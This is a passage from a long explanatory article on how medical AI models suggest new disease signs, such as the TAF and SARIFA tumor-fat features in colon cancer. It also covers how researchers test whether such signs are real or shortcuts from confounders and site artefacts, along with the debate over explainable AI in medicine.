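The two pathologists agreed on 90% of the cases. If each had called a fifth of the cases widespread at random, they would have agreed on 0.2² + 0.8² = 68%. κ is therefore (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.69, which matches the published value (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.80). L’Imperio and colleagues cite κ values of 0.23 to 0.28 for tumor cells in small vessels and 0.41 to 0.93 for tumor budding (single cells and tiny groups breaking away from the tumor's edge), both of which pathologists already report. The comparison somewhat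 favors TAF, because the two pathologists who rated it work at the same hospital and had calibrated their ratings together.

The team decided before the analysis to count TAF as present if it was multifocal or widespread. After adjusting for stage, patients with TAF died at 1.55 times the rate of the others (95% interval 1.07 to 2.25). For death from the cancer itself, the hazard ratio was 1.86, but the interval ran from 0.95 to 3.62, so the result could be due to chance. The team had planned the study's size to detect a hazard ratio of 2.5. With only 36 recorded deaths from the cancer, the study was too small to measure a weaker effect.

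The hazard ratios for the separate categories show which categories account for the effect. Each ratio compares patients in one category with patients who had no TAF, again after adjusting for stage.

| TAF | Patients | Death from any cause | Death from the cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unifocal | 26 | 0.91 (0.46–1.78) | 0.62 (0.14–2.73) |
| Multifocal | 31 | 1.00 (0.55–1.84) | 0.79 (0.23–2.74) |
| Widespread | 63 | 1.87 (1.23–2.85) | 2.29 (1.09–4.70) |

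Patients with unifocal or multifocal TAF died at about the same rate as patients with none, and only those with widespread TAF died at a higher rate. L'Imperio and colleagues call this association "quantity-dependent", but the risk appears to rise in a single step rather than gradually. The intervals for the two smaller groups are wide enough to include a moderate effect, so a gradual rise remains possible. Still, the planned threshold was in the wrong place, because it grouped 31 patients who had no visible excess risk with 63 who did.

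The team planned the analysis by category after seeing pilot data from 200 cases. If those cases are among the 258, the same data both prompted this analysis and helped confirm its result. The next study should therefore set "widespread" as its threshold in advance.

Widespread TAF still predicted death after the team adjusted for age, sex, small-vessel invasion, and tumor grade, type and location. The hazard ratio was 1.79 for death from any cause and 2.19 for death from the cancer. The second figure is shaky because the team had to estimate roughly ten quantities from 36 deaths. That is fewer than four deaths per quantity, and statisticians often want about ten.

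Deaths that L'Imperio and colleagues didn't attribute to the cancer were also about twice as common in patients with widespread TAF. Within two years, 25 of the 63 patients with widespread TAF had died (40%), compared with 32 of the other 195 (16%). The team attributed only 10 of those 25 deaths and 8 of those 32 to the cancer. The remaining deaths occurred in 24% of the widespread group and 12% of the others. Perhaps many of them were cancer deaths that the records missed, which the team acknowledges can happen. If not, TAF may partly reflect how frail or ill the patients were. Old age is an unlikely explanation because the analysis adjusted for age, but it didn't adjust for other illnesses.

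The study supports the claim that patients with widespread TAF die sooner, but it adds no evidence for the claim about the model, because nobody ran the model on the Italian slides. Google, which developed the model, helped fund and design the study, and several of its employees were co-authors, although they had no access to the complete data. The pathologists rated the slides without knowing the patients' outcomes, which protects against the most obvious kind of bias. A test at other hospitals, by pathologists with no link to the original team, would still provide stronger evidence than a larger sample from Monza.

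### The same sign, found by eye

While Google's researchers were identifying TAF from the Austrian data, pathologists in Augsburg, Germany, had noticed a similar feature under the microscope, which they called SARIFA, for "Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas". A growing tumor usually provokes inflammation or scar-like tissue, called stroma, which separates it from its surroundings. In a SARIFA, this barrier is missing, and at least one tumor gland or a group of five or more tumor cells touches fat cells directly at the tumor's advancing edge. *The SARIFA biomarker in the context of basic research of lipid-driven cancers* describes the two features as very similar but not identical and notes that both appeared in the same year.

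Members of both teams later compared TAF with SARIFA in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues, 2024). They looked for SARIFA in the patches that Wulczyn and colleagues had published, and found it in all 25 of the most typical TAF patches and in 117 of 175 TAF patches overall (67%). In the other TAF patches, a strip of stroma or inflammation often lay between the tumor and the fat, or only mucus touched the fat. None of the 125 patches from other clusters showed SARIFA.

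This overlap is good evidence because the two discoveries could have gone wrong in different ways. The model might have learned something specific to the slides from Graz, such as how the laboratory stained them, but the pathologists in Augsburg used different slides. The pathologists might have been swayed by a theory about fat or by a few memorable patients, but the model's results came from thousands of cases and didn't depend on a theory. Neither mistake would be likely to lead to the feature that the other team found. An arbitrary choice among the 200 clusters would probably not have matched SARIFA this well either, because only a handful of them could.

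Both teams linked tissue at the time of surgery to later deaths, so a confounder such as late diagnosis could mislead both, and comparing their results would not reveal the error. Their agreement therefore strengthens the claim about the population much more than any claim about the cause.

The result for the 125 other patches is also less impressive than it looks, because many of them probably contained no fat and so could not have shown SARIFA. A harder test would use only patches from other clusters that contain both tumor and fat. The reviewers should also not know which group each patch came from, and the paper's methods do not mention hiding the labels.

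Reitsam and colleagues then asked whether being close to fat matters even without direct contact. Of 207 tumors from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public American collection, 69 had SARIFA. Among the other 138, 45 had TAF and 93 had neither feature. Overall survival in these 138 patients tended to be shorter with TAF than without it, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.22). With such small groups, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

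If direct contact is what matters, the pathologists' definition is more precise than the software's cluster. A cluster groups patches by overall appearance, so it can't easily separate two pictures that differ only in a strip a few cells wide. The pathologists' definition is also easier to apply, since "touching" needs no cut-off for distance. Even so, the reviewers disagreed most often about whether a thin rim of stroma lay in between. The software could still save pathologists work by finding where on a slide they should look.

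### What could the fat be doing?

One proposed explanation is that fat cells feed the tumor. In 196 of the American tumors, Reitsam and colleagues measured gene activity by how much RNA the cells made from each gene. Tumors with TAF had about 4.6 times as much RNA from FABP4 and 3.8 times as much from CD36, two genes whose proteins help cells take up or transport fatty acids. Patients whose tumors had high levels of this RNA also died sooner by most measures.

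However, fat cells themselves make a lot of FABP4. The measurements came from whole pieces of tissue, so a piece with more fat will contain more FABP4 RNA even if the cancer cells haven't changed. When the team compared tumors with SARIFA and tumors with only TAF, the genes that were more active with SARIFA included ADIPOQ and PLIN1, which are typical of fat cells. More fat in the SARIFA samples could explain this difference. Reitsam and colleagues call for methods that measure RNA at each location in the tissue, which could show whether cancer cells that touch fat differ from cancer cells elsewhere in the same tumor.

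Contact with fat could also result from aggressive growth rather than cause it. A tumor that breaks down surrounding tissue quickly, or that the immune system fails to contain, may reach fat before any barrier can form. Wulczyn and colleagues mention obesity, bowel inflammation and an irregular, infiltrating tumor edge as further possibilities. Pathologists had linked that kind of edge to poor survival long before either feature was named.

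Experiments are the best way to decide between these explanations. Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues (2026), in *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, cite preclinical work on ovarian cancer in which blocking FABP4 reduced tumors. That makes the feeding explanation more plausible, but researchers would need to run the same kind of test in colon cancer.

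### Thousands of patients for SARIFA, 258 for TAF

Most new evidence since 2023 concerns SARIFA. Foersch, Harb and colleagues (2025), in *Stroma areactive invasion front areas (SARIFA) in 1,298 pT3/pT4 colorectal cancers*, tested it at three other German hospitals. All the tumors were T3 or T4, which mostly answers the objection about depth. SARIFA was present in 41% of the tumors, and two pathologists agreed almost perfectly on a sample of 150 cases (κ = 0.917).

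Patients with SARIFA died of the cancer at 3.72 times the rate of the others. Adjusting for stage, tumor budding, grade and several other factors reduced the hazard ratio to 1.73 (95% interval 1.37 to 2.19), so a good pathology report already contains much, but not all, of the information SARIFA provides. A high level of budding was a stronger warning sign, with a hazard ratio of 4.08 in the same analysis.

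The 2026 meta-analysis by Reitsam and colleagues combines this study with five others. SARIFA was associated with a hazard ratio of 1.77 for death from the cancer (5,932 patients) and 1.53 for death from any cause (4,545 patients). The results varied little between groups of patients in Germany, the Netherlands, Finland and the United States. However, all the studies were retrospective, and six were too few to check whether disappointing results had gone unpublished. Two of the four authors helped to develop SARIFA, although researchers elsewhere carried out some of the largest studies.

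A single spot is enough to call a tumor SARIFA-positive, whereas unifocal TAF carried no visible excess risk in Monza. This apparent conflict may not be real, because the intervals for unifocal and multifocal TAF reach 1.78 and 1.84, and both include the 1.53 that the meta-analysis found for SARIFA. Many of the single spots in Monza may also have lacked direct contact. Reitsam and colleagues take the Italian results as a hint that more contact means more risk, but the difference between unifocal and multifocal TAF in those results is weak support for this. Counting the spots of each kind in the same patients could settle the matter.

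The number of slides also matters if one spot is enough to call a tumor SARIFA-positive. Foersch and colleagues found SARIFA in 31% of T3 tumors when they had one slide and in 38% when they had two or more. A hospital that examines fewer slides will therefore miss some cases, and its SARIFA-negative patients will appear to have slightly worse outcomes than they should.

A doctor deciding about chemotherapy needs to know whether a patient is likely to benefit as well as whether the patient is at high risk, because some high-risk tumors may not respond to the drugs. In a large Dutch group, patients with SARIFA lived longer if they had received treatment after surgery, while the benefit was smaller or absent in patients without SARIFA. But Reitsam and colleagues report that the difference in benefit between the two groups was not statistically significant. Doctors had also chosen who got treatment,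 probably favoring fitter patients. A trial that rated SARIFA beforehand and assigned chemotherapy at random to stage II patients would show much more reliably whether SARIFA predicts who benefits.

### Liver cancer and mesothelioma

Models of other cancers have also led researchers to named features, though the evidence for these is less complete. For liver cancer, Liang and colleagues developed the PathFinder framework. Tsinghua University's announcement, *Lingjie Kong's group published 'Deep learning supported discovery of biomarkers'* (2023), describes it as a way to help pathologists discover new tissue biomarkers from models that already predict well. PathFinder led the researchers to one feature, the pattern of necrosis (dead tissue) in the tumor.

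The review *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Detection and Implementation of Biomarkers* reports that PathFinder analyzes how different types of tissue are distributed across a slide, and that the team used slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas and a hospital in Beijing. Starting with known tissue types makes a pattern much easier to name than TAF was. If software has already labelled each area as tumor, necrosis or another known type, a pathologist can describe any pattern it finds in those terms and measure it. But such a method can't find a kind of tissue that is missing from its list, whereas TAF came from clusters that nobody had labelled in advance.

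Other researchers studied a different risk score for liver cancer and named quite different features. *Exploring prognostic indicators in the pathological images of hepatocellular carcinoma* lists changes in the liver's small blood vessels, prominent structures in the cell nucleus, the size of the nucleus relative to the cell, and inflammatory cells. Both lists could be right, since many different features can make a tumor look dangerous, but they don't support each other the way TAF and SARIFA do.

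Mesothelioma is a cancer of the lining around the lungs and other organs, usually caused by asbestos. Courtiol and colleagues (2019) trained a model called MesoNet to predict how long patients would survive. Their abstract reports that it worked on a French collection and on cases from The Cancer Genome Atlas, and was more accurate than current pathology practice. The regions that contributed to its predictions were mainly in the stroma, rather than among the tumor cells as one might expect.

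The abstract links these regions to inflammation, cellular diversity and vacuolization, which means small bubbles inside cells. Owkin, the company that built MesoNet, also lists inflammation and cellular diversity in *AI can identify regions of tumour unexpectedly predictive of patient survival*, but it has "vascularization", the growth of blood vessels, in place of vacuolization. The difference may be a slip. Owkin describes the features as under further study. A pathologist who wanted to test them on new patients would first need to know whether to look for vacuolization or vascularization.

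## How can a sign of disease be told from an artefact of the data?

A feature can raise a classifier's score and be more common in patients with the outcome, yet have nothing to do with the disease. For example, Lang and Cole-Lewis trained a classifier to detect low hemoglobin in photographs of the front of the eye, and its score rose when their image generator, StylEx, made the eyeliner on the upper lid thicker and denser. Make-up obviously doesn't cause anemia, but other features that StylEx found are harder to judge.

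### Eyeliner, corneal arcus and collarbones

The panel suspected that sex linked the two, and thicker eyeliner also raised the classifier's score for "female". The invented numbers below, for a clinic with 1,000 women and 1,000 men, show how sex can create such a link.

| | With eyeliner | Low hemoglobin | Without eyeliner | Low hemoglobin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 600 | 90 (15%) | 400 | 60 (15%) |
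| Men | 20 | 1 (5%) | 980 | 49 (5%) |
| Everyone | 620 | 91 (14.7%) | 1,380 | 109 (7.9%) |

Across the clinic, low hemoglobin is nearly twice as common in patients who wear eyeliner as in those who don't. Within each sex, it is equally common with or without eyeliner. The eyeliner only indicates that the patient is probably a woman. A classifier could still use it to do better than guessing, even on held-out patients from this clinic, but it would miss anemic men and wrongly flag healthy women who wear it.

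The second finding concerns corneal arcus, a pale ring near the edge of the cornea that is common in older people. Making the ring thicker lowered the predicted chance of high HbA1c. This surprised the panel because HbA1c tends to rise with age, so they expected a sign of age to raise the prediction. But the photographs came from a screening programme for diabetic eye disease, which refers its sickest patients elsewhere, and the panel suspected that the older patients who remained were unusually healthy.

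A hypothetical programme starts with 1,000 older patients, all with an arcus, and 1,000 younger ones without. Blood sugar is high in 400 of the older patients and 300 of the younger ones. Over the years, the programme refers 300 of those 400 older patients elsewhere, but only 30 of those 300 younger ones. Among the remaining patients, 14% of the older group (100 of 700) and 28% of the younger group (270 of 970) have high blood sugar. The arcus now goes with lower blood sugar, although it went with higher blood sugar at the start.

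This kind of selection is hard to correct because the patients needed for a fair comparison have left the dataset. The panel's explanation could also be wrong, and perhaps younger people with diabetes control their blood sugar less well. Photographs from everyone's first visit, before any referrals, would help to decide between these explanations. If the panel is right, the arcus in those photographs should be associated with higher blood sugar.

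The third finding came from a classifier that predicted whether a patient's hospital record listed them as Black. Moving the clavicles (collarbones) higher in a chest X-ray lowered the score. The panel first considered portable X-ray machines, which staff use at the bedside when a patient can't stand, but these should have the opposite effect. Clavicles sit higher in portable X-rays, and Black patients in the United States are hospitalised at higher rates, so higher clavicles should raise the score.

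The panel also considered a curved upper spine, which often comes with low bone density, but this again predicted the wrong direction. A third possibility is that the training data were unusual, with a higher ratio of White to Black patients among the bedside images than among the standard ones. This fits the observed direction, but Lang and Cole-Lewis say a complete explanation needs further investigation.

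A larger upper lung lowered the same classifier's score for Black race, and the panel considered this a likely confounder too. Large upper lungs are a sign of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and studies disagree about whether Black patients have this disease less often or get tested for it less often. Bones that stood out more clearly raised the score. Some studies report differences in average bone density between racial groups, but the panel declined to call this a biological difference, because nutrition and environment also affect bones.

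### Comparing similar patients

The simplest test is to stratify, which means comparing patients within groups that have the same value of the suspected confounder, such as women with women. In the invented clinic, this shows that eyeliner does not help predict disease among women. The test is much less informative for men, because only 20 of them wear eyeliner and one case more or less would change the result completely. Dividing patients further by age, camera and skin tone soon leaves many groups empty.

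Stratifying also works only for recorded confounders, and it can remove a real effect. If smoking widens retinal veins partly by causing cardiovascular disease, comparing only people with equally diseased hearts and vessels will hide part of smoking's effect on the veins. Age is especially difficult to handle because it affects the risk of many diseases. A model that uses age may be using either a shortcut or a legitimate risk factor, as *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2022) discusses.

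Reweighting counts some patients more heavily than others so that the suspected feature becomes equally common in the groups being compared. It keeps every patient and avoids splitting the data into small groups. *Discovering mechanisms underlying medical AI prediction of protected attributes* (Gadgil, DeGrave and colleagues, 2024) uses this method, under the name "removal via balancing", to measure how much of a classifier's accuracy a named feature explains.

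The team trained classifiers to predict a patient's sex from magnified photographs of skin lesions. They used 45,924 images for training and 23,461 from other sites for testing, where the classifiers reached an AUC of 0.782. To find out what the classifiers used, the team grouped visually similar images into clusters, then compared the clusters with the most predicted men to those with the fewest. Body hair was the obvious difference. They then balanced the training data for hair, retrained the classifier and repeated the comparison, which pointed to the stickers that doctors use to mark lesions. Generated pairs of "male" and "female" images suggested further features.

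Removal via balancing gives each test image the weight

weight = 1 / P(patient's sex | feature)

For example, suppose hair is visible in the photographs of 60 out of 100 men and 20 out of 100 women. Men make up 75% of these 80 images, so each man in them gets a weight of 1 / 0.75 and each woman in them 1 / 0.25.

| | Images | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with hair | 60 | 1.33 | 80 |
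| Women with hair | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| Men without hair | 40 | 3 | 120 |
| Women without hair | 80 | 1.5 | 120 |

After weighting, hair is equally common in men and women. A classifier that answers "man" whenever it detects hair is right for 70% of the original images (60 men and 80 women) but only 50% of the weighted ones. A classifier that relies on something unrelated to hair keeps its accuracy. The share of performance that the feature explains is

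share = (AUC before − AUC after) / (AUC before − 0.5)

Hair explained about 37% of the performance. Hair, age, redness, rulers, stickers, pigmentation and gel together explained about 44%, so balancing all seven would lower the AUC from 0.78 to roughly 0.66. Stickers explained very little, but only two test images contained one, so the classifier may have learned to use stickers without the test revealing it.

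These percentages don't show which features are artefacts. Hair is a real sex difference, since men tend to have more body hair, while a ruler in the picture is not, but the calculation treats both the same way. Balancing hair also partly balances anything correlated with hair, whether or not the classifier uses it. Gadgil and colleagues say the method doesn't establish causes. For the retinal signs of sex, it could still show how much of a classifier's AUC depends on differences correlated with vessel branching or the ring around the disc.

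In another experiment, the team showed that such shortcuts can impair diagnosis. They selected images so that melanoma was linked to one sex in the training data and to the other in the test data. When the link was perfect in both, the melanoma classifier did worse than guessing. With a milder link (odds ratios of 0.5 in training and 2 in testing), its AUC was 6% lower than with no link. Such reversals also occur naturally, since the odds ratio ranged from 0.475 to 1.185 among the archive's sources.

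### Does a disease model use what it could?

Gichoya and colleagues showed that networks can predict race from chest X-rays, but this doesn't mean that a model trained to detect disease uses race. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (2026) examined the lists of numbers that nine such models produce for each X-ray. These numbers predicted sex with an AUC of 0.942 and distinguished Black from White patients with an AUC of 0.83. Removing the information about race changed the prediction of medical findings by only 0.0015. Removing the information about heart failure, which the numbers predicted less well (AUC 0.774), changed it by 0.018.

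The removal was linear, so it may have missed more complicated ways of using race. Accuracy still varied by 0.069 on average between racial groups, so a model can work less well for some groups without depending much on race.

In *Evaluating Shortcut Utilization in Deep Learning Disease Classification through Counterfactual Analysis*, Vigneshwaran, Stanley and colleagues (2026) used counterfactual images to test for shortcuts. Removing the traces of the scanning site lowered their classifier's performance to 0.65, and they attribute a 9% improvement to this shortcut. Removing the traces of sex changed performance by only 0.004.

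*AI alignment in medical imaging* (2026) uses a generator to test whether a prediction would change if a patient's sex or recorded race were different and everything else stayed the same. For race, it is hard to say what "everything else" includes. If White patients in the training data have more bedside X-rays, the generator may learn to move the clavicles when it changes the race. A change in the prediction would then be due to the X-ray machine.

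Some researchers try to remove confounders during training. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compares methods that separate information about the disease from information about a confounder inside the model. Like stratifying and reweighting, these methods require someone to suspect the confounder first.

### Other hospitals and other cameras

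A test at another hospital can expose artefacts that nobody has thought of. Hospitals differ in how they preserve, stain and scan tissue, for example. *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) examined slides from more than 3,000 patients with six types of cancer in The Cancer Genome Atlas, which contains slides from many hospitals. A network could identify which hospital a slide came from with average AUCs of 0.964 to 0.998, depending on the cancer. The AUC stayed above 0.85 after standard methods were used to even out the colours.

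Mutations, tumor stage and survival also vary between hospitals, so a model can predict them partly by recognising the hospital. In ordinary cross-validation, researchers divide the slides into, for example, three parts, train on two and test on the third, then repeat until each part has been used for testing. Each hospital's slides usually end up in all three parts. Howard and colleagues compared this with a division that kept each hospital's slides in a single part, so the model was tested only on hospitals it had not trained on.

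Of 56 features that were predictable under the ordinary division, 51 had a lower AUC under the stricter one, and 20 were no longer detectable. The AUC for genetic ancestry in breast cancer fell from 0.798 to 0.507. For three-year progression-free survival in one type of lung cancer, it fell from 0.589 to 0.485. Features with a clear basis in the tissue, such as tumor grade, mostly remained predictable, as did several mutations, including BRAF in bowel cancer.

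Some of the lost features may not be artefacts. Some mutations were rare, so chance could have affected their results, and a real sign that occurs mainly in one hospital's patients would also fail. But the ordinary division gives little assurance that a model predicting survival has learned anything about tumors.

Later work suggests that the problem is easy to miss. *Biased data, biased AI* tested two networks of the same design on 8,579 slides from more than 140 institutions in the same collection. Neither network had been trained to recognise institutions. Information extracted by the network trained only on non-medical pictures identified the institution with 70% accuracy. Accuracy was over 86% with the network trained to classify cancers from these slides.

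A model can also pass a test at another hospital by using an artefact present in both places. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) demonstrated this for COVID-19. Early in the pandemic, several teams had reported accurate detection from chest X-rays. Many had taken their COVID-19 images from one source and their other images from another, so a model could use any difference between the sources to identify the COVID-19 images.

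The team built a similar dataset from 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, mostly taken from publications and websites, and 112,120 earlier X-rays from one American hospital. When tested on X-rays from Spain, their networks lost half of their predictive performance. Training on the Spanish images and testing on the first dataset gave a similar drop, even though the Spanish images with and without COVID-19 came from the same region. Simpler networks did no better. The drop remained when the team counted only Spanish patients whose COVID-19 a radiologist could see on the X-ray.

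Attribution maps often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. To test whether the network relied on these letters, the team swapped them between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the X-ray without the disease and fell by a factor of nearly 300 for the one with it. The size of these factors partly reflects how extreme the network's scores can be, so the team also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. According to the published P-values, only four of these swaps raised the score of the X-ray without COVID-19 by more, and none lowered the score of the other by more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image also raised the score.

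The letters didn't help on the other dataset, but the position of the shoulders differed in the same way in both datasets. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of COVID-19. The half of the performance that disappeared is good evidence of shortcuts, but their estimate for the other half is less certain, because a network's ability to recognise sex in the images from Spain doesn't prove that the COVID-19 classifier used it.

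For the same reason, a second clinic in Los Angeles would be a poor test of the eyeliner explanation, because women there probably wear make-up too. A better choice would be a place where men and women wear equally little make-up. Researchers can also search a dataset for particular artefacts before training a model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that each respond to a single artefact, such as sharpness or contrast, and checked whether they could separate X-rays with and without COVID-19. They could in COVIDx, a widely available collection that computer scientists assembled, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. Passing this check rules out only the artefacts the networks respond to.

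### Outcomes that the feature should not predict

Another test uses a control outcome, which shares the suspected confounder but has no plausible link to the feature. For example, thyroid disease is more common in women. If eyeliner predicts both thyroid disease and low hemoglobin, and both links disappear when women and men are analyzed separately, the eyeliner is probably only a sign of sex.

A stricter test of the COVID-19 classifiers would be to run them on X-rays from 2018, when nobody had the disease. If images from one hospital still scored much higher than images from another, the difference would have to come from something other than COVID-19, such as the machines or the patients' other illnesses.

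Deaths from other causes can serve as a control outcome for the tumor adipose feature (TAF). If patients with widespread TAF also died more often of infections or heart disease, the feature might partly reflect frailty. This wouldn't be conclusive, because doctors may have recorded some cancer deaths under another cause. Good controls are hard to choose. For example, lung cancer would be a bad control for a retinal sign of smoking, since a genuine sign of smoking should also predict lung cancer.

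### Changing the suspected cause and taking a new image

If researchers suspect that the classifier responds to eyeliner, they can photograph patients wearing it, then photograph them again a few minutes later after they have washed it off. The patients' hemoglobin will not have changed, so a lower score on the second photograph would show that the classifier responds to make-up. This test is more convincing than using a generator to remove the eyeliner from the picture, because the generator might also change the colour of the eyelid.

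For tissue slides, a laboratory can cut two neighbouring slices from the same tumor, send them to different hospitals for staining and scanning, and compare the model's scores. Correcting colour in software is an imperfect substitute for this test. Howard and colleagues added an artificial staining fault to the slides of 23 of 69 patients from a single hospital, and a network then identified those 23 perfectly. The most effective colour correction reduced the AUC only to 0.934.

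For the clavicles, researchers could compare bedside and standing X-rays of the same patient. Taking extra X-rays would expose patients to unnecessary radiation, but many hospital patients already have both kinds from the same week.

These experiments can show that a suspected artefact affects the score, and how strongly, but not that whatever remains is a sign of disease. For example, the classifier may still recognise women by their eyebrows after everyone has washed off their makeup.

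### Following patients and experimenting in the laboratory

Following the same people over time removes many confounders, including unrecorded ones, because traits such as ancestry and recorded sex usually stay the same. Blood donation allows a quick test of this kind for hemoglobin. Lang and Cole-Lewis cite a 2022 preprint by Mitani, Traynis and colleagues which, according to its title, found that retinal photographs capture hemoglobin loss after blood donation. Eyeliner could explain such a result only if donors changed their make-up between photographs.

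Other things can still change at the same time. Giving blood also temporarily lowers blood volume, which might affect the vessels regardless of any change in hemoglobin. A comparison group that sits in the same chairs but donates later would account for the time spent sitting, the lighting and the second photograph, but not for the lost volume. The problem is greater for diseases that develop over years, because patients get older and start new treatments, and the clinic may buy a new camera.

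Laboratory experiments give the most control over a cause. Researchers could raise blood sugar in some animals but not others, keep everything else the same, and examine the glands along the eyelids. If the glands changed, high blood sugar could plausibly explain the pale eyelid margins that StylEx found. But the margins of patients in Los Angeles could still be pale for another reason, such as medication or make-up. Animals can also be a poor model for a particular sign. Mice have no macula, so they can't help much with a signal there. A laboratory result is the strongest evidence about the mechanism, but it still needs to be supported by evidence from patients.

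### Why plausibility is a weak filter

Asking experts which features make sense is a poor substitute for these tests. Experts judge a feature by what they already know, so they tend to reject signs that are new and accept artefacts that look familiar. In 2018, for example, an ophthalmologist would have had good reason to doubt that a photograph of the retina could reveal a person's sex.

The COVID-19 study shows how the opposite mistake could happen. When DeGrave and colleagues used a generator to make COVID-negative X-rays look COVID-positive, it made the lungs cloudier, as radiologists would expect, but it also changed the lettering and the edges of the image. A radiologist who noticed only the lungs might have approved classifiers that, the team estimated, relied on shortcuts for most of their performance.

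If higher clavicles had raised the score for Black race, the explanation about bedside X-rays would have sounded convincing, and the panel might not have looked further. The panel noticed the problem only because the explanation predicted a direction and the result went the other way.

Experts are more useful for suggesting what to test. Once the panel had suggested that sex might explain the link between eyeliner and low hemoglobin, anyone with the patients' records could check whether the link held among women alone.

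## When is an explanation a scientific claim, and when is it a story told afterwards?

Suppose a classifier gives a retinal photograph a high score for heart disease, and a doctor attributes the score to the patient's narrow arteries. If the arteries had been wide, the doctor might have pointed to a small bleed instead. An explanation that someone could have adapted to any result is a story told afterwards. It may be true, but the result gives no reason to believe it. It becomes a scientific claim once someone has said what evidence would count against it and looked for that evidence. Doctors, computer scientists and philosophers disagree about how often explanations of medical AI meet this standard and when they need to.

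### Explaining one patient's score

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) consider a doctor who has to decide about one patient. They argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to help that doctor trust a model, see how it reaches its decisions or notice when it is biased, although many people hope they will. They also caution against requiring explanations for models in clinical use.

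Their main worry is that people fill the gaps in an explanation with what they expect. If a map marks the lower left lung on an X-ray, and the lung looks cloudy there, the doctor will probably assume that the cloudiness raised the score. But the classifier may have responded to the edge of the heart. A researcher with 500 X-rays could test this, but the doctor has one patient and has to decide today.

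Some explanations come from a second, simpler model that imitates the one making the decisions. Babic and colleagues warn in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) that the two models can agree about a patient for different reasons. For example, the original might respond to blur in the photograph, while the explanation from the simpler model cites the patient's age. According to Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, a trade-press report on the article, Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding" because users wrongly believe they understand the original model better.

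Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, defend explanations against such criticisms. In their 2022 preprint of the same title, they point out that every technology has failure modes, and that a flawed method can still be useful if people know its flaws and how to counter them. For example, researchers fooled SHAP by exploiting its use of unrealistic inputs, which suggests leaving such inputs out of the calculation. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, likewise conclude that explanations are useful, though no "silver bullet".

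This addresses technical flaws well, but it deals less well with the problem of expectations. A doctor who sees the explanation they expected has no reason to suspect an error, even if a training course has warned them about this bias. With models trained on patient outcomes, the doctor often can't see the sign at all, so they can't judge whether the explanation fits the patient.

### Building a model that needs no explanation

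In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practices. She wants developers to build models that people can understand from the start, such as a short list of points for age, tumor stage and other known risks. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which she co-wrote, doubts that high-stakes decisions ever require a black box and adds that most people who use machine learning don't try to build an interpretable model.

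A points-based model needs features that someone has already named. Yamashita and colleagues' model, which predicts sex from seven retinal measurements, is roughly the kind Rudin recommends. Its AUC was 0.78, compared with 0.97 for Poplin and colleagues' network. The two teams studied different populations, but the gap is large. For now, a researcher who accepted only interpretable models would lose much of this signal.

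The BagNet that Ilanchezian and colleagues trained partly supports Rudin, since it performed as well as an ordinary network and shows how much each small patch of the photograph contributed to its score. But nobody can say what in a patch of the macula counts towards a "female" score, so the way a model adds up its evidence can be completely transparent even when nobody knows what the evidence is.

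Rudin's advice is more convincing for the model a hospital finally uses than for the search that comes before it. A survival network led researchers to the tumor adipose feature (TAF), but pathologists can now see TAF under a microscope, so a simple score based on stage and widespread TAF wouldn't need the network. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote similarly considers opacity a problem to the extent that it makes it harder to ensure that a model works for new patients, or harder for doctors and machines to make good decisions together.

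### Does it matter where a hypothesis came from?

Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, draws on an old distinction between the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with ideas, and the context of justification, in which they give reasons to believe them. He argues that an opaque model is harmless in the context of discovery because scientists justify the idea by other means.

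In one of his examples, mathematicians suspected a connection between certain geometric and algebraic properties of knots. They trained a network to predict an algebraic property from the geometric ones, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They then measured how strongly each input affected the network's error and used this to narrow the geometric properties to three. They guessed a formula from these, constructed unusual knots for which it failed, and refined it into a theorem. The proof doesn't involve the network, so people can accept the theorem without understanding the network.

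His other example is predicting where aftershocks happen. The best existing theory achieved an AUC of 0.583, while a network reached 0.85. Researchers compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found three that explained nearly all the variation in those predictions. Duede argues that the improved theory is justified by its agreement with physics and its own predictions, so it doesn't matter whether the network represents these quantities internally.

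Zednik and Boelsen (2020), in *The Exploratory Role of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, go further and argue that explanation methods can also aid discovery by helping researchers find out what a model actually models. A model that seems to predict diabetes, for instance, might mostly predict which patients get tested for it. The journal version, *Scientific Exploration and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes how these methods can help medical researchers refine their questions and give them a starting point for investigating causes. *Put it to the Test* also argues that explanation methods can lead to scientific understanding if researchers embed them suitably in their research.

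The knot theorem is an unusually favourable case because a proof is equally valid wherever the conjecture came from. Medical hypotheses depend on statistical tests, which mean little when run on the same data that suggested the hypothesis. The earthquake researchers likewise need to test the three quantities on aftershocks they didn't use to choose them. So researchers can ignore the origin of a medical hypothesis only if they test it on new data and report how many other hypotheses they tested.

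### Evidence about the world or a look inside the model?

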